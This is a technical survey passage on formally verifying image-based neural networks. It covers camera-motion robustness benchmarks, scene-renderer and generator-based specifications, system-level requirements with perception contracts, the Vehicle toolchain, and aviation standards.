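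An airliner approaching at 70 metres per second covers 10 cm in about 1.4 milliseconds. According to the sideways formula, if a level camera is 100 metres above the ground, moving it by 10 cm shifts the ground in a 32 × 32 picture by less than a fiftieth of a pixel. At a sharp edge, this changes a pixel value by less than 0.02. If the runway test used the same tolerance of 0.01 as the others, the tolerance would add a comparable change to every pixel. The 16% may therefore partly reflect a loose enclosure. It may also reflect the training, which included rotated and shifted pictures but no method for making the network robust to small pixel changes.

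### MetaRoom and real camera movements

MetaRoom, a VNN-COMP benchmark for indoor robots, covers much smaller movements. Its networks sort pictures of objects into 20 classes, and its images are projections of a dense point cloud of an indoor scene. Ladner and colleagues give examples in which the camera may move up to 0.00001 metres (a hundredth of a millimetre) or turn up to 0.00025 degrees in either direction.

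A robot that drives at one metre per second and takes 30 pictures per second moves 3.3 cm between pictures, more than 3,000 times the MetaRoom distance. If it turns at 30° per second, it turns 1° between pictures, 4,000 times the MetaRoom angle of 0.00025°. MetaRoom images are 56 pixels wide. If the camera's view is 60° wide, turning the camera by the MetaRoom angle shifts the picture by about one five-thousandth of a pixel. With smooth interpolation, even a pixel on a sharp black-and-white edge would change by only about a twentieth of one step on the 0 to 255 scale.

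In MetaRoom, however, each pixel shows the nearest point in the cloud along its line of sight, so its colour can jump when a different point comes to the front. The benchmark records only the lowest and highest value of each pixel. If several pixels jump, the resulting box contains every combination of their old and new colours, including many that no camera position produces.

Verifiers in 2026 could handle wider ranges than MetaRoom's tiny ones, since the three best tools each proved 93 of its 100 properties and found counterexamples to six. Many small ranges can also be joined to cover a larger movement. Covering a 1° turn in steps as wide as MetaRoom's takes 2,000 queries, which is feasible if each takes a few seconds. But a real camera can turn in three ways and move in three directions at once, and dividing each of these six quantities into 2,000 parts would take 2,000⁶ queries, or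 about 6 × 10¹⁹. A proof for realistic movement therefore needs enclosures that stay tight over much wider ranges and over several quantities at once.

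## Defining the set of images with a simulator or a learned model

The camera formulas start from a photograph that someone has already labelled, so a proof covers only altered views of that photograph. Seshia and colleagues propose starting from a description of the scene. For a self-driving car, the description s would list the cars, pedestrians and cyclists around the vehicle, their positions, and the properties of the road. A rendering step R turns the description into an image x = R(s). The set of images of a pedestrian can then be defined as R(s) for every s that includes a pedestrian and lies within a given range. A verifier can use this definition if the range and R are both defined exactly.

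### Semantic robustness

Seshia and colleagues use scene descriptions to define a kind of robustness in which similar scenes must lead to similar outputs:

for all s, s′, x and x′, s ≈ s′ and R(s) = x and R(s′) = x′ ⇒ f(x) ≈ f(x′).

Seshia and colleagues call this property semantic robustness. Two scenes might count as similar if the only difference is that a pedestrian is at most 10 cm further to the left, even if some pixels change from black to white. They leave both ≈ signs undefined because much work remains on choosing the scene parameters and on relating R to the network's real operation.

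The formula shares a weakness with global robustness. It doesn't mention the right label, so a network that never reports a pedestrian satisfies it. But the description already states whether there is a pedestrian, so a specification can require the right label directly:

for all s in B, f(R(s)) = label(s),

where B is the permitted range and label(s) reads the answer off the description. This supplies both parts missing from the ideal specification, the set of images and their true labels. It also avoids the circularity argument, because R only has to turn descriptions into images.

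This formula is sometimes impossible to satisfy. If a lorry completely hides a pedestrian, the image is the same as it would be without the pedestrian, so no classifier can label both scenes correctly. The specification has to exclude such scenes or count only visible pedestrians.

### Dividing the scenes into tiles

Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, used scene descriptions for what they call the first proof that a network is correct, within a stated tolerance, on every input of interest. Their network takes a 32 × 32 greyscale picture of a straight road and estimates the camera's distance from the centre line and its viewing angle. The camera can be up to about 2 metres from the centre line and turned up to 60° either way. A ray-tracing formula gives the brightness of every pixel for any position and angle in this range.

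A simplified version with only the distance shows how the proof works. Let the camera's offset range from −2 to 2 metres, and divide this range into four tiles. For each tile, a program computes the lowest and highest brightness each pixel can have, which gives a box of images. A verifier then computes the lowest and highest output, l′ and u′, that the network can produce on that box. If the true offset in the tile runs from l to u, the error is at most

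max(u′ − l, u − l′).

With some invented outputs, the calculation looks like this:

| True offset (m) | Network's output on the box (m) | Limit on the error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 to −1 | −2.1 to −0.8 | 1.2 |
| −1 to 0 | −1.3 to 0.1 | 1.3 |
| 0 to 1 | −0.1 to 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.9 to 2.2 | 1.2 |

The error is therefore at most 1.6 metres anywhere. Much of this limit comes from the width of the tiles, since even a perfect network would get a limit of 1 metre. Smaller tiles lower the limit. For example, if the outputs for true offsets from 0 to 0.5 metres range from −0.1 to 0.7 metres, the limit for that tile is 0.7 metres.

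Yang and Rinard used 960,000 tiles, each about half a centimetre wide and a tenth of a degree high. The calculation took about 15 hours on 40 processors and proved that the network is never wrong by more than 63 cm or 7.13°. Sampling found actual errors of 46 cm and 4.08°, so these limits are not very loose. Across 99% of the range, the proved limit for the distance was 13 cm.

The method also works for classifiers. A tile passes if all its scenes have the same true label and the network gives that label throughout the box. The number of tiles is the main obstacle. Adding a scene parameter with 100 settings, such as the brightness of the light, would raise the computing time on the same machines from 15 hours to about two months, and adding a second such parameter would raise it to 17 years.

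### Taking the definition from a driving simulator

Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues, in *CAMUS*, apply the idea to the simulators that carmakers use to train and test driving software. Nobody can define a pedestrian exactly, but a simulator g contains a working definition, namely whatever pattern of pixels it draws when its settings s include a pedestrian. The formula to prove is

for all s in S, Φ(s, f(g(s))),

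where S contains every possible setting and Φ is the safety requirement. Φ can refer to s, and so to the number of pedestrians and their positions.

A proof of this kind would cover combinations of conditions that no test designer thought of. Girard-Satabin and colleagues recall a fatal crash in which a car's camera failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. If a simulator has settings for truck colour and sky brightness, the formula includes that combination automatically.

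Their experiment is much simpler and uses black-and-white grids in which each white pixel is an obstacle. The network must output "change direction" if there is an obstacle in the bottom half. The solver Z3 proved that the network never misses such an obstacle. The proof took 0.04 seconds for 3 × 3 images, 30 seconds for 5 × 5 and 434 seconds for 7 × 7. None of the three other solvers finished the 7 × 7 case within an hour.

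The simulator can produce only 19,650 different 7 × 7 images, so running the network on all of them would have been quicker. However, the formula requires only that each pixel be black or white, so the proof covers nearly all of the 2⁴⁹ (about 6 × 10¹⁴) such images. A network that always outputs "change direction" would also pass, so Girard-Satabin and colleagues define a second property against false alarms.

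A realistic simulator may have thousands or millions of settings, and the formula would have to include its program. Girard-Satabin and colleagues leave that to future work. They suggest splitting the driving network in two to make the proof reusable. The first part, p, recovers the settings from the image and has to satisfy ‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε for every s. The second part decides what to do. Engineers could then verify p once and change only the second part for a country with different traffic rules.

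### Generators trained on images

If nobody can program the rendering step, developers can train a network to do it. In *Verification of Neural Networks: Specifying Global Robustness using Generative Models*, Fijalkow and Gupta use a separate generator for each digit. Each is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which takes a list z of random numbers and learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Connecting the generator to the classifier gives a single network that turns z into a label.

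Let G_c be the generator for digit c. Fijalkow and Gupta call a classifier (ε, δ)-robust if, for every digit c and a random z,

Pr[for all z′, ‖z′ − z‖ ≤ ε ⇒ f(G_c(z′)) = c] ≥ 1 − δ.

The budget ε now limits changes to the generator's input, so it allows changes in the shape of a stroke as well as in its brightness. Checking this was out of reach for them. A single z took between dozens of seconds and a few minutes, and a good estimate needs tens of thousands. They instead searched for counterexamples, which they found in less than a minute, and measured how often classifiers label generated digits correctly:

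| Classifier | MNIST test set | Ordinary generator | Generator trained on altered digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, ordinary training | 99.80% | 99.38% | 93.80% |
| Large, trained on altered digits | 99.84% | 99.25% | 97.66% |
| Adversarially trained | 99.6% | 98.87% | 93.17% |

The altered digits are rotated, sheared or shifted. The three classifiers score almost the same on the test set, but their scores differ more on images from the second generator. Fijalkow and Gupta write that networks with robust training perform well on these images, but the adversarially trained network scored slightly lower than the ordinary one.

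A generator doesn't always produce the intended digit. Five people looked at 100 images from one generator and correctly identified 96. The other four were unrecognisable or looked like the wrong digit. A classifier that agrees with people should score about 96%, and a higher score may mean that it assigns the intended digit even to images that people can't recognise. Because the sample was only 100 images, the true share of bad images could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%.

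Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, train generators to alter a given image instead of drawing one from scratch. The aim is to cover changes such as snow or fog, which have no simple formula. For an image a, the perturbation set is

S(a) = {G(a, μ(a) + zσ(a)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ}.

Here μ(a) and σ(a) are the outputs of two more networks, which estimate the typical alteration for this image and how much it varies. The classifier must give every image in S(a) the recorded label. Once the generator is connected to the classifier, a verifier has to consider only the short list z. Wu and colleagues trained generators for changes in scale, brightness, contrast and blur on MNIST, and for brightness and fog on CIFAR-10.

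Most image generators end in an S-shaped function such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. Many verifiers handle only functions made of straight pieces, so Wu and colleagues enclose the curve between straight lines and look for a counterexample. If the counterexample exists only because the lines are too loose, they tighten the enclosure around that point and try again. They report that classifiers trained with such shifts in mind have significantly higher certified robustness against them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats this finding for robust training in general.

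Verifiers have competed on queries of this kind since at least *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023). In 2026 the benchmark had 72 queries about one MNIST classifier and a generator that had learned to shear digits. Shearing has an exact formula, so this benchmark is better for comparing verifiers than for showing the need for a learned generator. The limit δ is also hard to interpret because, unlike an angle, it has no unit, and the same δ allows different amounts of change for different images and generators.

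### Replacing an aircraft's camera

Work with generators has advanced most on networks that steer vehicles. The controller in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) uses camera images to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centre line. A generator produces each image from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two random numbers that account for changes in the surroundings. Ladner and colleagues give the range of these numbers as −0.8 to 0.8. The verifier therefore works with four inputs instead of 128 pixel values.

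*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) obtained its 128-pixel images by reducing colour pictures of 200 × 360 pixels to 8 × 16 in grey. It also replaced the generator with a smaller network that imitates it. The proof therefore applies to an approximation of the generator, which itself approximates the camera.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, point out that a range of random numbers in a GAN does not correspond to any clear range of conditions. An engineer cannot tell from a proof for −0.8 to 0.8 how dark it may get. In the paper's own generator, the vehicle's state determines the picture's geometry, and inputs for physical quantities such as lighting adjust its appearance. This generator reproduced pictures outside its training set more faithfully than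 GANs with up to 130 times as many parameters.

Akinwande and colleagues also improved the verifier. On an emergency-braking task, where the proof also has to follow the car's motion, an earlier verifier had left 38% of the starting states undecided when a GAN stood in for the camera. The new verifier decided every state, either proving it safe or finding a failure. With the new generator and colour pictures, it decided more than 80%. They note that the guarantee holds for the real system only as far as the generator is faithful. They trained the generator on simulated pictures, so its close agreement with those pictures does not show that it matches a real camera.

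A reconstructed 3D scene, such as MetaRoom's point cloud, can also serve as R. The room, its objects and the lighting stay fixed, so a proof covers only that room.

### Networks as conditions in a formula

A second network can also decide which images a specification covers, with no generator at all. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, give the example that a self-driving car has to stop in front of a stop sign. If g is a network that recognises stop signs and f is the network that drives, the property could read

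for all x, g(x) = "stop sign" ⇒ f(x) = "stop".

Existing verifiers can check this with little extra work because both sides are networks. In the specifications of Mangal and colleagues described earlier, g is the vision-language model CLIP.

But x ranges over all of pixel space, including random noise that g classifies as a stop sign, so a counterexample may be meaningless. The formula also leaves out any real stop sign that g fails to recognise. If neither network recognises snow-covered signs, the property can hold even though the car will drive past them.

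*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) describes a way to exclude the noise. It examines a network developed by Audi that suggests the next point for a car to drive to. One property is that the network must never suggest steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. The researchers trained a small extra network, the characterizer, to recognise right-hand bends from the values in one of the driving network's last layers. The verifier then had to analyse only the layers after that layer.

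The researchers limited the values entering those layers to the ranges they had recorded on training images from a stretch of the German A9 motorway, to keep out noise. They also limited the differences between neighbouring units. Within these limits, they proved that the network never suggests steering far left on a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight on, and suspect the network itself is the cause.

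The proof assumes that the characterizer recognises every right-hand bend. If 20% of pictures show such a bend and the characterizer misses one in 50 of them, the proof leaves out 0.4% of all pictures. Some characterizers were far less accurate. For vehicles in the next lane, accuracy was close to chance, probably because the driving network's last layers no longer contain information that the network doesn't need.

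### The size of the region an activation pattern covers

The activation patterns of Geng and colleagues work in a similar way, except that the condition comes entirely from the network under test. The 84% coverage they report for a verified pattern applies only to test images of the digit 1 (959 of 1,135). Patterns built the same way for the other digits fit between 71% and 82% of their test images. They also proved that no image, real or not, can fit the patterns of two digits at once. With the looser patterns, built only from units that always agreed on the training images, they could construct an image that fit both patterns for any pair of digits.

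On CIFAR-10, patterns let them use boxes ten times as wide, but at that width they verified only three of the seven images they tried, and only against one wrong class per image. On MNIST, they started from seven images with known counterexamples at a pixel budget of 0.05. Restricting the boxes to the pattern removed all of these counterexamples, and they could still verify six of the seven images at 0.3.

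In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) try to enlarge the region that a verified pattern covers. A pattern with fewer units covers more inputs, so their basic algorithm removes units one at a time and keeps each removal if the verifier can still prove the property.

They illustrate the gain on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for which the correct region is known. The table shows how much of the "weak left" region each specification covers in one kind of head-on encounter.

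| Specification | Share of the region |
|---|---|
| Boxes around three reference points | 4.23% |
| Pattern from the same three points | 10.61% |
| Pattern from the whole region | 26.36% |
| The same pattern without unnecessary units | 32.43% |

Even the best pattern leaves out two thirds of the region. The researchers could estimate which units matter in VGG-19, a large network that classifies photographs, but current tools could not verify the resulting pattern.

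### The generator's error

Every proof that uses a generator is about R(s), and nobody has proved that R matches the camera. Wu and colleagues call this the obvious limitation of their approach. If R produces images that no camera would, the verifier may report one of them as a counterexample. Wu and colleagues recommend inspecting each counterexample to see whether the classifier or the generator is at fault, and retraining the generator where necessary. If R cannot produce certain real images, the error is much harder to notice, because the proof succeeds without covering them. For example, a generator trained on summer photographs would not produce a snow-covered sign.

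One VNN-COMP benchmark checks a generator directly. The generator produces an image of a vehicle at a requested distance, a second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier tries to prove that the two distances always agree closely. This can reveal some mistakes, but the second network is also unverified, and agreement between the two does not show that the generator can draw every vehicle the camera might encounter.

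Fijalkow and Gupta tested how much the choice of generator matters by training two generators on separate halves of a larger collection of digits. Several classifiers scored about the same on both. This suggests that the choice of training images had little effect, but the generators had the same design and training procedure, so both could fail to produce the same kinds of images.

Engineers can also measure how closely a generator matches real photographs. Wu and colleagues rely on a theorem that if a generator of their type is trained well enough, it can with high probability reproduce a real altered image to within a small distance β. To check this for a finished generator, engineers could take 3,000 new photographs and search for scene parameters that reproduce each one to within β. If they succeed every time, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of photographs that R cannot match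 is 0.1%. They must choose β before looking at the photographs.

The measured error can then become a margin in the specification. Instead of checking only R(s), the verifier checks every image within β of it:

for all s in B and all x, ‖x − R(s)‖∞ ≤ β ⇒ f(x) = label(s).

If this holds and the matched scenes have the right labels, the classifier correctly classifies every photograph that R can match, so its error rate is at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence.

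If the classifier made no mistakes on the same 3,000 photographs, testing it on them would give the same limit without a generator or a verifier. One clear advantage of using a generator and verifier is that the measurement of R doesn't involve the classifier, so it remains valid however often developers retrain the classifier, unlike a limit from a reused test set.

The other possible advantage is coverage of rare scenes, such as the white truck against a bright sky. The proof includes these scenes, but 3,000 ordinary photographs can't show whether R renders them accurately. Confidence in that has to come from knowing how R works, and a ray tracer that follows the laws of optics gives more reason for it than a network trained mostly on common scenes.

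The margin β also has to be small. If R draws a sharp black-and-white edge a tenth of a pixel from its true position, β must be at least 0.1. That is about three times the pixel budget of 8/255, at which certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is already low. Including small shifts among the scene parameters would help, because R could then match the edge's position exactly, leaving β to cover only noise.

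A third safeguard is to check each new image while the system is running. Yang and Rinard know of no practical way to decide whether their road scene can produce a given picture, but a program can easily search for a verified box that contains it. But the top half of every picture in their scene is black sky, so every box fixes those 512 pixels at 0. A real photograph with a single sky pixel at brightness 1 out of 255 would lie outside all 960,000 boxes. Without a margin for noise, the check would reject almost every photograph.

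A monitor for Audi's network checks the values in the network's last layers instead of the pixels. It raises a warning whenever a value leaves the range recorded on the training images. This tolerates ordinary noise much better than checking pixels, but it can miss the images that matter. If a network doesn't respond to a snow-covered sign at all, its last layers produce the same values as for an empty road, so the monitor raises no warning.

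## Specifying the system that uses the classifier

A scene description contains the positions of a car and everything around it. Engineers can use these positions to specify what the car must do without specifying what its camera network must report for each image. Seshia and colleagues recommend this for systems whose networks imitate human perception. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) make the same point about lane keeping in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*. A lane is hard to define by pixel brightness, but the requirement that a car stay in its lane is fairly obvious.

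### The braking example

Seshia and colleagues use the example of an automatic emergency brake. A network looks for obstacles in the camera's images and passes its findings to a controller, which can apply the brakes. The requirement for the whole car is

G [AV moving ⇒ dist(x_AV, x_env) > Δ].

AV is the autonomous vehicle, x_AV and x_env are the positions of the vehicle and an obstacle, and Δ is the minimum safe distance. G is an operator from temporal logic, a logic for statements about time, and means that the condition in brackets holds at every moment. The formula means that whenever the vehicle is moving, its distance to any obstacle is greater than Δ.

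This is easy to state because speed and distance are physical quantities. Nobody has to define a cow in pixels, and the car still brakes if the network mistakes a cow for a horse. But a car that never moves also satisfies the formula, so a useful proof needs a requirement that the car make progress. It also needs a model of how other road users behave, because no moving car can satisfy the formula if another driver cuts in just ahead.

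The formula also makes some of the network's errors matter much more than others. Suppose the car drives at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and must stay 2 metres away from the obstacle. It needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop, so it must start braking while the obstacle is more than 27 metres away. If the camera takes 10 pictures per second and the obstacle comes into view at 60 metres, the network gets 17 pictures before the car is too close. If the brakes stay on once applied, the network only needs to detect the obstacle in one of those pictures.

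Hsieh and colleagues expect this kind of analysis to be less strict than verifying the network alone, because it can allow an occasional wrong label. Repeated errors are the main danger. A network that can't distinguish a white truck from a bright sky will probably miss the truck in all 17 pictures, because they show the same obstacle in the same light. If the network missed each picture independently with a probability of 10%, the probability of missing all 17 would be only 10⁻¹⁷.

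The calculation determines when the network has to detect an obstacle, but not which images contain one. To get a precondition for a verifier, engineers would still have to describe how scenes become images, for example with a generator. Seshia and colleagues derived constraints on a network's inputs from the requirement for a whole system. They describe these constraints as guidance on where to search for counterexamples, not as a specification for the network.

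### The embedding gap

Cordeiro and colleagues describe a general form of this problem, which they call the embedding gap. People state requirements about objects, metres and switches, while a verifier works with lists of numbers. A program that uses a network f therefore needs an embedding function e, which turns meaningful quantities into the network's inputs, and an unembedding function u, which turns its outputs back. The program as a whole uses the combination u(f(e(·))). Proving something about the program takes three steps:

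1. The network has a property Ξ, which concerns its raw inputs and outputs.
2. If a network has Ξ, its combination with e and u has a property Φ, which concerns meaningful quantities.
3. If the combination has Φ, the whole program has the desired property Ψ.

Engineers can prove the first step with a neural-network verifier and the third with an interactive theorem prover, in which a person builds a proof and the computer checks it. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues write in *Vehicle* that neither tool is suited to the second step. Verifiers can't reason about arbitrary conversion programs, and in a theorem prover the user would have to write out Ξ by hand, possibly for tens of thousands of inputs.

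Even a simple conversion can change the meaning of a property. In an example from Cordeiro and colleagues, an input is either "Yes", stored as 0, or "No", stored as 1. The exact condition is "x = 0 or x = 1", but every "or" makes verification take much more computation, so people usually write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1. The verifier may then report a counterexample at x = 0.97, which is neither a yes nor a no. Of the eight tools that Cordeiro and colleagues compare, only the specification language Vehicle addresses the embedding gap.

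### How Vehicle divides a proof

Daggitt and colleagues demonstrate Vehicle on a car driving along a straight, 6-metre-wide road in a changing cross-wind. A small network receives the current and previous readings of the car's sideways position and returns a change in sideways velocity. The car must never leave the road, provided that the wind speed shifts by at most 1 per time step and the sensor is off by at most 0.25 metres.

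| What has to be proved | Tool |
|---|---|
| A controller that respects a certain limit keeps the car on the road | Agda, the proof checker |
| The limit in metres corresponds to a limit on the network's raw numbers | Vehicle's compiler |
| The trained network respects the limit on raw numbers | Marabou, a neural-network verifier |

Let r and r′ be the previous and current readings, measured from the centre of the road, and let c be the network's output. The limit is that

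−1.25 < 2r′ − r + c < 1.25

whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre. Simple arithmetic shows why this is enough. If p and p′ are the true positions, the car would move on to 2p′ − p without any change in velocity or wind, so its next position is 2p′ − p + c plus the shift in the wind. Replacing the readings with true positions changes the sum by at most 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, and the wind adds at most 1. The total stays below 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres, which is half the width of the road. In Agda, the researchers extended this argument to any number of time steps by induction.

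The user reads and writes only metres, but the network takes numbers from 0 to 1. The embedding function converts a reading r, between −4 and 4 metres, to x = (r + 4)/8. Vehicle thus converts the range from −3.25 to 3.25 metres to 0.09375 to 0.90625. If x₀ is the current input, x₁ the previous one and y the output, a violation of the lower limit becomes 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≤ 2.75. Marabou searches for inputs that meet this condition or the matching one for the upper limit. If it finds none, the network satisfies both limits.

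Vehicle can also turn the specification into a loss function for training, although training with it doesn't guarantee that the network will satisfy the specification. Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda that the translations into verifier queries and loss functions are sound. They haven't proved this for the export to Agda, and proofs in Agda that use the exported specification rely on Vehicle's record that Marabou succeeded. The record includes a hash of the network file, so the proofs fail if someone retrains the network afterwards.

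Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that Vehicle isn't easy to apply to computer vision. In the wind example, the embedding function is one line of arithmetic. With a camera, engineers can treat photographs as the meaningful quantities. The embedding then only resizes and rescales them, but Φ has to define which photographs show a pedestrian. Engineers can instead use scenes, which makes Φ simple, but the embedding then has to include the light, the lens and the sensor. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) uses scenes. Its method computes limits on every pixel when objects in the scene move, then follows those limits through the controller and the vehicle's motion to find which states the vehicle could reach. The method covers only the changes that its geometric formulas describe.

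### Perception contracts

Hsieh and colleagues treat the camera and the network as a single component that receives the true state of the world and returns an estimate of it, so they don't have to describe images. They then work out how wrong the estimate can be before the vehicle becomes unsafe.

Later work calls this limit a perception contract. It is a function M that assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of acceptable estimates. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it by two conditions:

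- **Conformance:** for every state x and every environment e in the stated ranges, the estimate o(x, e) is in M(x).
- **Correctness:** the system meets its requirement even if perception may return any value in M(x).

If both hold for all the states the system can reach, the real system meets its requirement.

In the braking example, suppose the controller brakes fully once the estimated distance is 35 metres or less. Since the car moves 2 metres between pictures, the camera always takes one picture when the true distance is more than 27 metres and at most 29. The contract only needs to require an estimate of at most 35 metres for this picture. At 29 metres the network may therefore overestimate the distance by up to 6 metres, and at 50 metres any estimate is acceptable. For a network that returns labels, the contract could accept "car", "cow" or "unknown object" at 28 metres but not "empty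 road".

Hsieh and colleagues built such contracts for a lane-keeping car and a robot that drives between rows of corn. They used linear regression to place the centre of each set where the network's estimates tend to fall. They then made the set as large as they could while keeping the system safe, and checked the result with a program-analysis tool. More than 90% of the network's estimates fell inside these sets in some conditions, but far fewer did in others, partly because the safety condition was so strict.

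Correctness is an ordinary proof about a controller and the laws of motion. The undefined part of the problem remains in conformance, because conformance depends on how the camera turns every scene into an image. Hsieh and colleagues measure conformance on samples rather than try to prove it.

### A contract for landing an aircraft

Li and colleagues tested a contract on a simulated aircraft that lands using a camera. A network finds certain points of the runway in each picture, and a geometric algorithm uses them to estimate the aircraft's position and angles. During the last 2.3 kilometres, the aircraft has to stay inside a series of shrinking boxes.

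The program first learns a contract from sample estimates and computes all the positions the aircraft might then reach. If any lie outside the boxes, it divides the starting positions into smaller groups, removes lighting conditions that cause large errors, and repeats the process. After 12 rounds, it proved that any perception system that conforms to the contract would keep the aircraft inside the boxes.

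To measure conformance, Li and colleagues used a standard inequality for the number of samples,

n = −ln(δ)/(2g²),

where g is the allowed gap between measured and true conformance, and δ is the chance that the gap is larger. For a gap of one percentage point and a δ of 0.1%, this gives about 34,500 samples. They used 40,000 and found that 92.4% of the estimates conformed. Strictly, the inequality applies to a contract chosen before sampling, whereas their algorithm fits the contract to the same samples.

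The remaining 7.6% is the larger problem because the proof assumes that every estimate conforms. In 30 simulated landings under the permitted lighting, about 410 of 30,000 estimates broke the contract, an average of nearly 14 per landing, so the proof may not strictly apply to most of these landings. All 30 still met the requirement, although one left the region predicted by the proof. These results are useful evidence, but 30 successes show only that the failure rate is below about 10%, with 95% confidence.

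The contract was better at identifying dangerous conditions. When Li and colleagues simulated ten landings in the lighting they had removed, eight violated the requirement. In a second test, a drone flew through a series of gates, and only 72.4% of the estimates conformed. All 20 simulated flights in permitted conditions succeeded, while 19 of 20 in other conditions failed.

### Correcting estimates while driving

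A controller can't look up M(x) while the vehicle is moving, because it doesn't know the true state x. It can instead use the inverse contract M⁻¹(y), which is the set of all true states that could have produced the estimate y. If the camera reports an obstacle at 40 metres, and in fog the true distance could be anywhere from 26 to 45 metres, the controller can act as if it were 26 metres.

Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, learned such sets from data and used them to land a quadcopter safely, where a controller without them failed. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, applied a similar method to simulated cars that follow a lane and keep their distance from the car in front. Their correction kept the car safe in 33 of 45 scenarios in which perception errors had made the original system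 unsafe. The corrected scenarios took only 2.8% longer to complete on average, so the car was not braking all the time.

Miao and colleagues attribute the other 12 failures to gaps in conformance, where the learned set did not include every state that could have produced the estimate. They learn the sets with a Bayesian neural network, which also outputs its uncertainty. The safety of the correction therefore depends on another trained network that has not been proved correct.

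Developers can also account for the consequences of errors when they design the perception network. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) illustrates this with a pendulum filmed by a camera. The controller keeps the pendulum within 45° of upright if it receives perfect estimates. Since some errors are unavoidable, the aim is a network that makes fewer of the errors most likely to let the pendulum fall.

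### Conditions that allow harmless mistakes

Another way to account for consequences is to change the postcondition. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, point out that a self-driving car may be able to mistake a dog for a cat, but not a tree for another car. They assign a distance d(i, j) to each pair of labels and require

Σⱼ d(i, j) · P(j | x) ≤ τ,

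where i is the true label, P(j | x) is the probability the network gives to label j, and τ is a chosen threshold. For CIFAR-10, they took the distances from WordNet, a database of how words are related, and set τ to 0.23. This makes different animals count as similar, and likewise different vehicles.

Suppose the distance from dog to cat is 0.1 and from dog to truck is 0.9. If the network gives a picture of a dog probabilities of 0.6 for cat, 0.35 for dog and 0.05 for truck, the probability-weighted sum of the distances is 0.105, and the network passes even though it labels the picture "cat". If it gives 0.7 to dog and 0.3 to truck, the label is correct, but the sum is 0.27 and the network fails.

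A second condition limits the expected error in the sum computed by a program that reads handwritten digits and adds them up. If the network reads a 3 and a 5 as two 4s, the sum is still 8, so the wrong labels are harmless. For two digits, Qin and colleagues allowed an expected error of at most 1. A network that reads one digit correctly but gives a 10% probability to reading the other, a 0, as a 9 has an expected error of 0.9 and passes, although an error of 9 might be unacceptable in some uses, such as accounting.

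These sums also use the network's own probabilities, which may not match how often it is wrong. The condition limits an average, which doesn't describe what happens when a program acts only on the most likely label.

Verifying the conditions worked well for small changes to the image. On CIFAR-10, for pixel budgets up to 6/255, the share of images for which the verifier couldn't prove the condition and an attack couldn't break it was below 0.9%. For sums of digits, the share was below 1.5% up to 2/255 and about 13% at 6/255. Verification also revealed differences between networks with similar accuracy. For two such networks on CIFAR-10, the verifier proved the condition on label distances for 93.5% and 84.3% of test images.

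Qin and colleagues changed only the output side of the specification. They note that defining the reasonable inputs to a digit classifier is difficult, and use boxes around test images instead. Someone also has to fill in the table of distances. WordNet measures how closely words are related, which is a poor guide to harm on a road. A bicycle and a lorry are both vehicles, but a car has to respond to them very differently.

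### Operating conditions and industrial standards

Engineers in regulated industries usually limit their claims about a system to its operational design domain, the stated conditions in which it is meant to work, such as weather, distance and lighting. Hsieh and colleagues suggest using measured conformance to help set these limits.

The landing aircraft example shows why separate limits on each condition may not be enough. Li and colleagues describe ambient light on a scale where 1.0 is normal. Perception was poor in much of the range below 0.6 and above 1.15. It also failed at nearly normal levels, from 0.95 to 1.1, when the sun was at an angle of 0.25 to 0.4 radians and its glare hid the runway. At the same sun angle, perception was reliable in dim light of 0.4 to 0.6 because the sun made up for the darkness. A correct domain therefore has to describe combinations of conditions, and the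 aircraft needs a way to tell which combination it is in.

Li and colleagues also warn that their measurements apply only if the conditions in use follow the same distribution as their samples. For a verifier, the domain is a precondition about the world. A precondition such as "daylight without fog" rules out many scenes, but it doesn't define the images the remaining scenes can produce.

Published standards and guidance on neural networks have mostly dealt with properties that engineers already know how to write. ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. In the same year, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published ForMuLA, a report on formal methods for machine learning in aviation. Its main example is a network that estimates the remaining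 useful life of mechanical parts from sensor data. These inputs have physical meanings, as in ACAS Xu, so engineers can require, for instance, that the estimate not rise as signs of wear increase. They cannot write this kind of rule for the pixels of an image.

SAE International and EUROCAE have also worked together on ARP6983/ED-324, a standard for developing and certifying aviation products that use machine learning. This process standard covers how developers work and what evidence they collect. Following such a process can make a runway detector more trustworthy, but doesn't supply a formula for what a runway looks like.

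### Proofs for whole AI systems

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, extend the idea of specifying the whole system to AI in general. They propose a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof of safety or a limit on the probability of failure. They cite self-driving cars as a case where people can formalise the safety of the whole system but not correct object detection.

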